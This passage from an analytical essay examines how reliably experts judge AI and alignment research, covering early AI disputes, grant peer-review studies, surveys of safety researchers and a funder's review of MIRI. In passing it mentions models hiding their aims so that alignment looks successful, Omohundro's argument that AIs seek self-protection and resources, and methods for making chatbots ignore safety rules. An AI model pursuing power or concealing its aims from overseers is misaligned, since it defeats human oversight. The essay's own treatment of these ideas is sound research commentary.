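A fair judge in 1969 could have agreed with Pierce about the evidence. Programs then recognised about 100 words with roughly 95% accuracy, and many experiments showed little except that a program had worked. His claim about native speakers was much weaker, because it relied on how people recognise speech and he gave no argument that machines must do it the same way. His complaint about standards held up better. When the American defence research agency expanded its funding for speech research in the 1980s,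 it made groups report their error rates on shared test recordings, which made progress easy to see.

### A study of AI predictions

Famous disputes are a poor sample for judging how well people predict AI. Armstrong and colleagues also used a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern.

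This is good evidence that most of the dates were wrong, since they disagree so much. It is weaker evidence that experts were no better than anyone else, because two groups of predictions can be equally spread out without being equally accurate. Armstrong and colleagues use earlier research on expertise to explain the poor performance. People become good judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI do neither, and nor do people judging plans to align superintelligence.

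The study's other part examines five well-known predictions. For each, Armstrong and colleagues extracted a claim that evidence could contradict, listed the assumptions behind it, and asked how reliable it should have seemed at the time. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The proposers were the best experts available and had divided the problem sensibly, yet they were badly wrong. Dreyfus proved more reliable, although by every reasonable measure they should have been more reliable than him.

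The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from his 1999 forecasts for 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one assessment and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgement. They considered 42% impressive because the forecasts were often specific, but admitted that this is hard to judge in hindsight. The study has no comparable score for another forecaster.

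A fourth case comes from the theory behind alignment. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems built for almost any goal would try to protect themselves and gain resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that this could happen, but found that his stronger claim, that it very probably would, needed extra assumptions. One was that such AIs would differ from the many humans who do not pursue power. The fifth case was the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even there they found a testable claim, that AI built on rules and labelled symbols would not succeed.

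Credentials would have misled a funder in one of the most important early disputes. But these five cases were chosen for their fame, so they can't show how often experts or outsiders are right. Studies of peer review, which compare many research proposals with their results, provide better evidence about how useful expert judgement is.

### Testing the usual lessons

The success of neural networks does not by itself show that neglected programmes are worth backing, because it is only one case, picked after it succeeded. A fair test would list every programme that AI researchers had given up by about 1970 and count how many came back. McCarthy named some of the others in his review, including automaton models, random search and "sequence extrapolation". Most people have never heard of the rest, but sequence extrapolation has had a revival of a kind. Large language models learn by predicting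 how text continues, though they work quite differently from the early programs.

If two of 50 neglected programmes revived, the chance of revival was 4%, but someone who knows only those two will think it was close to 100%. Histories of AI make this overestimate worse. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that AI insiders and developers wrote most of them, and people whose programme died are less likely to have written one. Olazaran reports that the official history of the perceptron debate changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

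Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a supposed historical pattern by imagining that events had gone slightly differently. If video games had not created a market for cheap graphics processors, neural networks might still have been unfashionable in 2012, and the case for neglected programmes would lack its best example. A narrower lesson holds up better under this test. By 1969 supporters of multilayer networks could name the obstacle in their way and say what they would gain by removing it. ARC can now name its next obstacle, trained networks, but has much less reason to be sure of the gain. Most work in agent foundations identifies neither the next obstacle nor what would be gained by removing it.

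Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, drew a different lesson in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use growing computer power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He noted that adding human knowledge usually helps at first, which would explain why Lighthill saw knowledge-heavy programs doing best in 1972.

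The early cases only partly support Sutton. A single-layer perceptron cannot learn XOR with any amount of computing power, so Minsky and Papert were right to oppose building bigger ones. General theorem provers relied on search, and the combinatorial explosion used up any extra computing power. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in the 1980s, spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on parallel computers for logical reasoning, with little lasting effect on AI. Scaling works once somebody has found a method that keeps improving with size, and in 1969 nobody could say which method that would be.

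Critics sometimes did stop good work. The *Lighthill Report* caused a loss of confidence in British AI that lasted almost a decade, and Pierce's views closed a leading speech laboratory for several years. Elsewhere, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s despite its failures. Critics did most damage where one institution controlled most of the money. Speech research survived because IBM and others did not depend on Bell Laboratories, while perceptron researchers had few other funders once ARPA preferred their rivals.

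### Capability and safety

All these disputes were about building something that would work, and success was easy to recognise. In 2012 even people who had dismissed neural networks for years could see that a neural network had an error rate of 15% on ImageNet, while the runner-up had 26%. Delay also did little harm. Neural networks were out of favour for the 17 years between Minsky and Papert's book and the revival of 1986, and the world went without some useful technology for a while. Lakatos set no time limit for judging a research programme, which was reasonable in cases like this, but alignment research has to succeed within a limited time.

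A programme for building AI also needs to succeed only once, after which other people can copy the method. But an alignment method has to keep working in situations its developers did not test, and a failed method can look successful if the model hides its aims.

The 1958 demonstration is a small example of this problem. The perceptron scored 97 out of 100, and a spectator could easily have believed that it recognised squares, but it had learned only which part of the retina was active. Rosenblatt's colleagues could reveal this by moving the square or showing the machine a triangle, and the perceptron could not detect that it was being tested.

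## How well experts foresee which research will succeed

Funders usually have to choose between projects before anyone has built or tested anything, unlike the people who watched the perceptron in 1958, who could see a working machine. So they ask experts to read proposals and score them. Science agencies have kept these scores for decades, and researchers have used them to check whether experts agree about the same proposal and whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research.

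### Agreement between reviewers

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a test on 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the NSF had funded. They sent the proposals to new reviewers and compared the new scores with the NSF's decisions. The Coles concluded that a second, equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25 to 30% of the decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed 50%, so the reviewers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. These rates would be different at an agency that funds one proposal in ten.

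Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found even less agreement. They imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement, in either their scores or their written comments, about which applications were better. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that one reason is that reviewers, though individually consistent, disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower the score.

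The 25 applications were all fairly good, though. The NIH eventually funded every one, some immediately and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration for grant review in which measured agreement often falls to zero among proposals of similar quality, even if reviewers agree adequately over the full range. In a later experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down. Agreement was still low, so the narrow range of quality can't be the whole explanation.

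According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the correlation between two reviewers' scores is often between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* set a hypothetical bar for funding and checked how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. The high agreement on poorer applications is weak evidence that reviewers are good at spotting bad research, because even careless reviewers will usually agree to reject if few applications clear the bar. Reviewers' actual scores also differed more for the poorer applications.

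*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, the research area, and the depth of the review. Several of these had a detectable effect, but most effects were small. A funder is therefore unlikely to fix the problem just by choosing reviewers differently. Some disagreement is also useful, because a statistician and a biologist should notice different faults in the same proposal.

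### Predicting what a grant will produce

In a 2015 article, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict the results of research grants. They followed 137,215 standard research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, counting each grant's publications over five years and the citations those publications had received by 2013. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the article with notes.

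Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) received about 20% fewer citations. Reviewers might have produced this result by favouring people with a good record, so Li and Agha also controlled for each applicant's past publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. The difference was still about 15%, which suggests that most of the scores' predictive power came from something other than the applicant's CV.

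The scores were most useful for identifying the most highly cited research. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. The scores did not help identify research that hardly anyone would cite.

These averages come from a huge number of grants, and a funder comparing two grants would often guess wrong. The average grant received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, so the difference that reviewers could predict was small compared with the variation they could not predict. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* draws its conclusion from a re-examination of the grants with scores of 20 or better, the range that matters when money is scarce. *Registered report protocol* quotes a wider literature review that calls peer review "at best,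 a weak predictor" of research performance.

### Why both findings can be true

Suppose reviewer *i* gives a proposal the score *q* + *eᵢ*, where *q* is the proposal's true quality and *eᵢ* is the reviewer's error. Let quality have a variance of 1 across proposals and each reviewer's errors have a variance of 4, so the errors are typically twice as large as the differences in quality. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is at the low end of what studies usually find.

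If the variance of a reviewer's error is four times the variance of true quality, the correlation between one reviewer's score and true quality is 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45. This is higher than the correlation between two reviewers' scores because only one of the two quantities contains an error. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the error variance to 4/3 of the variance of true quality and raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 4/3), or about 0.65. Ten reviewers would raise it to about 0.85. A panel whose members rarely agree can therefore still be fairly good at finding the better proposals.

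Averaging doesn't remove an error that the reviewers share. Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues found evidence of such an error in an experiment published in 2016. In a real grant competition at a leading medical school, they randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers and collected 2,130 scores. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, so they were not simply favoring colleagues.

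Boudreau and colleagues compared reviewers' scores with novelty, not with results, so they could not say whether the novel proposals deserved their low scores. Li and Agha found that scores did best at identifying the most influential papers, but their data included only funded grants. If reviewers reject a novel proposal and nobody else funds it, it produces no papers to count.

### AI ideas before and after the experiments

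Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by paying researchers to carry out ideas chosen at random. The ideas came from an earlier study in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Experts had written some of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the others. Reviewers had then scored them without knowing which were which.

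For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Both groups of reviewers used scales from 1 to 10.

| Average score | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
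|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four scales. The AI ideas had started ahead and finished behind, although the final difference was too small to be statistically significant with 43 projects. Current models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is weak evidence about the quality of their ideas, but the findings about reviewers are less likely to be out of date.

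When reviewers saw only an idea, they often assumed it would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might not work. Reviewers of the finished papers looked at the results and noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Some AI ideas had also impressed people by promising expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Excluding the six affected ideas did not change the conclusions.

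The average scores of the human ideas held up quite well, but the early scores of individual ideas were poor predictors of their later ones. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most beforehand tended to get slightly lower excitement scores afterward.

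These correlations are very uncertain. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores were also opinions, from four or five reviewers per paper, and errors in them would hide some real foresight. In addition, all the ideas were about prompting language models. Still, the results give no sign that reviewers could rank the ideas well in advance.

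Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions against an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion. They collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the paper's tests. Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

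The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Choosing the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only by checking their answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding relevant papers, was right for 29 of the 45, or 64.4%, and for 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, the models Wen and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing.

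With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They were also choosing between methods that somebody had thought worth publishing or comparing, so the narrow range that affected Pier's study may have made this task harder too.

The same experiment shows that agreement can be misleading, because the experts' majority view was wrong about half the time. They also agreed only slightly more than coin-tossers would. Each expert agreed with the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority, which raises the figure. If five people toss coins, they will split five to nothing in 2 cases out of 32, four to one in 10, and three to two in 20, so the average share who agree with the majority is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32, or about 69%.

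Work published in 2026 has mostly tried to improve the machine forecasters. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on many results from public leaderboards, and the small models matched or beat much larger ones. It covers only NLP and has not yet measured how much such a forecaster would help someone choose what to work on. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still lists using experimental outcomes to improve ideas as an open problem.

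A machine forecaster needs thousands of past comparisons with known winners, and nobody has any for methods of aligning superintelligence. A model might learn to predict which interpretability tool will score better next year, but a funder still wouldn't know whether a better score brings anyone closer to that goal.

### What safety researchers think of the agendas

Surveys of safety researchers do cover whole areas of work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) analyses about 125 alignment researchers' answers to AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*. AE Studio, the company where Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work, recruited nearly all of the respondents through posts on the online forum LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one. There is no response rate because anyone in the field could answer. Only about 40% of the respondents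 had been in the field for two years or more.

Respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave). They were somewhat less excited about practical ways of aligning current kinds of models, less still about getting AI to solve alignment, and least about theoretical work. When asked what the community thought, they predicted this ranking accurately. But they generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

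Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour interpretability and evaluations because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They may be right, but they have a stake in the question, because their organisation, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches that they expect would fall into the unpopular theoretical category. The survey does not show whether respondents preferred interpretability because it was promising or because it was rewarding to work on.

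*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) recruited people more systematically. Between December 2024 and March 2025 it invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and 53 (about 10%) took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5.

A high rating for importance meant that solving a research area's core problems and applying the solutions would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high rating for tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score. They left out 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them.

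Research on forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25, but only three people rated its importance and only four rated its tractability. Tests for dangerous capabilities also scored very well. The areas closest to the agendas discussed here ranked as follows among the 76 that remained.

| Area | Closest agenda | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Rank |
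|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | Pragmatic interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | AI control | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 15 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Worst-case theory | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | Agent foundations | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 53 |
| Embedded agency | Agent foundations | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |
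| Feature and circuit analysis | Ambitious interpretability | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

One more respondent could have changed this ranking a great deal. If a fifth person had rated control 2 for both importance and tractability, its averages would have fallen to 3.6 and 3.8. That would have lowered its score from 17 to 13.68 and its rank from 15th to about 41st.

The averages also hide some sharp disagreements. Nine respondents rated the importance of monitoring AI agents, and their ratings had a variance of only 0.5. Seven rated feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network and how they work together. Their ratings averaged 3.43 on a five-point scale, but the variance was 2.95 (a standard deviation of 1.7), so some must have thought the work very important and others hardly important at all.

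Agent foundations ranked low partly because of the survey questions. People who expect a theory of agency to take decades can't say that $10 million will bring measurable progress in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage. But the importance question had no time limit, and about ten people who had chosen the relevant category still rated these areas below 4 on importance.

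A third survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026), covered 59 people at a meeting of leaders concerned with catastrophic risks. Each could pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14, far behind advocacy and policy. Respondents may still have thought technical research important, since the question was about where extra resources should go. They disagreed over how well alignment was going, and over whether getting AI to do alignment research is a real strategy or merely a hope.

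### Ten opinions that count as two

Most respondents to these surveys are safety researchers, who do not form their opinions independently because they study with the same people, read the same essays and apply to the same funders. O'Brien and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, a large funder, as a supporter of work on control, forecasting capabilities and testing AI agents. In AE Studio's survey, some respondents called the field small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders.

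Suppose ten experts estimate an agenda's chance of success, and each one's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 20/√10, or about 6 points.

Now suppose each error has a shared part and an individual part. The shared part, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, is the same for all ten experts because they learned it from the same teachers. The individual part, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, is independent for each expert. Each expert is still off by about 20 points, since 13.3² + 14.9² ≈ 20². Averaging reduces the individual part to 14.9/√10, or 4.7 points, but leaves the shared part at 13.3. The error of the average is then √(13.3² + 4.7²), or about 14 points. Two experts with fully independent errors would do as well, because 20/√2 is also about 14.

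If *n* experts are equally accurate and any two experts' errors have correlation *ρ*, they are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. In the example, *ρ* is 13.3²/20², or about 0.44, so ten experts are worth two. Asking 125 would raise this only to about 2.2, and no number of experts would raise it above 2.25.

Nobody knows how correlated alignment researchers' errors are (*ρ*). Measuring this would require comparing their errors, which we can't do without knowing which agendas work. Agreement alone is not enough to estimate it, because researchers also agree when they are all correct.

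Selection can make agreement even less informative. If 200 researchers consider an agenda with no merit, 5% mistakenly find it promising, and only those ten go on to work on it, a survey of the people working on it will find unanimous support even though the other 190 turned it down. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, and they call this a strong signal for funders. But the respondents chose which areas to rate, and people seldom spend years on a subject they consider unimportant or hopeless.

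Researchers also have a financial interest in the answer. A researcher asked whether another $10 million would help her field may answer honestly and still be too optimistic. But the reviewers in Boudreau's experiment were harsher on research close to their own. Perhaps specialists see more faults in a rival's proposal but are kinder to their field as a whole. No experiment has tested this on alignment researchers.

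Agreement among experts may also depend on what they read and who was invited. Attendees at the 2026 meeting received a list of essays, and some of the most popular argued for paying more attention to people who might use AI to seize power. The survey then found strong support for doing so. One critic called this an "echo chamber" and guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. If the organiser is right, the essays explain less of the agreement, but the range of views among those invited may still have been narrow.

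A funder can learn more from experts by consulting people who are likely to make different errors. These include researchers who considered an agenda and decided not to work on it, people who have left it, and specialists in nearby fields who gain nothing from its success. Statements against a person's own interest are also more informative than endorsements. Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC's most ambitious goals is more informative than the same figure from a rival, and Sharkey's judgement that interpretability had entered a crisis deserves extra weight because he works on it.

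### From projects to agendas

The grant studies and the AI experiments scored single projects, using outcomes that arrived fairly soon. Si's researchers had three months, Wen's experts predicted test results that already existed, and Li and Agha counted papers and citations over years. An alignment agenda may run for decades, and its intended outcome is the safety of a system that nobody has built. It could produce many well-cited papers without making that system any more likely to be safe.

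Projects within an agenda also share its central assumption. Suppose that assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and that each of ten projects has a 60% chance of contributing to safety if it is true and none if it is false. A reviewer who takes the assumption for granted will put each project's chance of success at 60%, when it is actually 12%. There is also an 80% chance that all ten will fail because the assumption is false. The reviewers in Si's study made much the same mistake when they scored ideas as if the methods would work.

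O'Brien's survey defines importance by what would happen if researchers solved an area's core problems, and tractability by whether money would bring measurable progress. Neither definition includes the probability that researchers will solve those problems before they need the answer, so an agenda could score 5 for both and still have almost no chance of reaching its goal in time.

Experts might judge agendas better than projects, because agendas may differ much more than two similar prompting methods or two good grant applications do, and large differences are easier to see. An agenda with an obviously missing step, for example, may be easy to judge. But the NLP researchers had far more practice and quicker feedback than anyone has with alignment agendas, and they still did no better than chance on their 45 pairs.

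Experts can at least judge finished work, as reviewers of MIRI's papers did for Open Philanthropy in 2016, and they can make checkable forecasts. For example, ARC's researchers and their critics could each give a probability that ARC's estimator will beat sampling on a specified class of trained networks by a certain date. A funder who collected enough of these forecasts would learn whose judgement to trust about an agenda's next few years, though good forecasters of near-term results might still be wrong about superintelligence.

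## A funder's review of agent foundations and what came after

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) was deciding how much to give MIRI, an AI alignment organisation. It paid outside experts to read some of MIRI's best work, and then published its reasons for the grant it made. MIRI, led by Nate Soares, had a budget of about $2 million a year and had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2013. Its researchers worked outside universities on problems that often belonged to no academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to assess the work.

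### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy examined five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about programs like itself, despite the limits Kurt Gödel discovered on what such systems can prove about themselves.

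The funder's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah is a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. Two advisers read each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers to help judge MIRI's technical progress. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, on logical induction, which existed only as a presentation and which MIRI had asked to keep confidential.

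Reviewers of both kinds found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought everything they had reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The exception was the theorem-proving paper, which its outside reviewer considered technically impressive and beyond what most computer scientists could have done.

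One adviser gave the correction of a bias in Q-learning, a common way to train an AI by reward, as an example of the research he would rather see. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are because it treats the highest of several noisy estimates as accurate. Researchers corrected this by using one set of estimates to choose an option and another to value it, which also improved modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but he expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

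Open Philanthropy also concluded that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support. It called this conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. But the advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

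The funder gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more researchers. It wanted to allow for the chance that its assessment was wrong and to keep an unusual approach going. It also wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention to the alignment problem as early as 2001, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

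Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by MIRI's newer staff, because it wanted to know what another employee would contribute and to avoid older work on which Christiano had collaborated. The five results were therefore not quite a sample of MIRI's best work. This was a sensible way to decide whether to pay for more staff, but it made the results poor evidence of how good the agenda could be.

### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

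Before the reviews began, Soares sent the funder his probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each written result good, "meh" or bad. He later published these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Result | Good | Meh | Bad | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | One was unexcited by the problem, the other "not extremely impressed" |
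| Learning patterns when answers arrive late | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, the other thought it added very little |
| Approximation algorithms | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews from outsiders and advisers together |
| Theorem provers that reason about themselves | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

His general expectation was right, though he had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One reviewer could not establish that the main result about late answers was valid, but suspected the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

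MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to discuss the work. If this is correct, the reviews are hardly evidence. Suppose the chance that MIRI had made substantial progress was 50% before the review. If reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time in either case, the chance remains 50% after a poor review. If they would be unimpressed only 60% of the time when there was substantial progress, and still 90% of the time when there wasn't, a poor review lowers the chance to 40%.

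MIRI correctly predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed, but someone who thought the research was weak would have predicted the same, so the forecast's accuracy does not favour MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected good work to look unimpressive because he thought that any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think he could have come up with it himself. Some scientific ideas are like that, but plenty of worthless ideas are simple too. An outsider who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can't judge the work by how impressive it looks and needs another method. Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

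Soares and the advisers both expected that, by default, people would not have a deep understanding of how the first AI systems smarter than humans reason. Soares thought the real disagreement was about two other points. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align such systems without that understanding, and easier for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Reviews of individual papers could not settle either point.

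### Logical induction

In September 2016, MIRI published the confidential result, which solved a problem better than the partial solutions in two of the reviewed papers. In ordinary probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them, so a consistent reasoner would know the trillionth digit of π. A real person or computer that hasn't calculated the digit can only give a probability of about 10% that it is a 5.

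One of the reviewed papers had a method for respecting logical relations, such as the fact that a digit cannot be both a 3 and a 5. The other had a method for learning patterns, such as how often 5 appears. The simplest versions of these methods did not work together. Logical induction respects logical relations and also learns patterns, by treating probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement.

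The one condition on the prices is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in statements that some distant digit of π is a 5. A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares collects $200 and eventually pays out about $100. She could repeat this forever, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. If shares in "this digit is a 3" and "this digit is a 5" cost 60 cents each, she could sell one of each for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. So in the long run, prices must also be consistent with the logical relations between statements.

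MIRI's researchers proved that a computer can calculate prices that satisfy this condition. Their algorithm considers more and more possible traders and keeps choosing prices that these traders cannot exploit. It is far too slow for practical use, which was not MIRI's aim. Soares said the goal was an ideal account of good reasoning, comparable to existing ideals that no computer can calculate even in principle.

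The guarantee also concerns what happens eventually. One adviser had already objected to this in an earlier MIRI paper. A system could meet the standard and still be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. Logical induction is a real advance on reasoning under logical uncertainty, but engineers responsible for safety can't use it to determine whether a particular system is reasoning well now, which they need to know.

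### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

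The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million a year that the funder had decided against in 2016. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical of the research, but the review changed its confidence in the weaker claim that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

A single enthusiastic expert can reasonably raise a funder's confidence in that claim, but how much depends on how many experts the funder consulted. Suppose each outstanding researcher has a 5% chance of becoming excited about mathematics that will never be useful for safety. A funder who asks one researcher and gets a very positive answer has learned a lot, but a funder who asks 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one enthusiast even if the work has no value for safety. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it asked.

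### Dewey's estimate

Dewey explained his own doubts in July 2017, a few months before the renewal, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Highly reliable agent design, the central part of MIRI's agenda, aimed to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Dewey reconstructed MIRI's argument for it as three premises and a conclusion.

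1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. If people have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Without such an account, therefore, people will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

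Dewey agreed with much of this, but he accepted only that *some* plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Soares replied that he would restate the third premise. He expected that a seriously flawed AI would most likely either not work at all or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would not use it. He worried instead that small early mistakes could make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. This version is more plausible, but it weakens the conclusion, because developers who notice that they cannot align a system can still choose not to use it.

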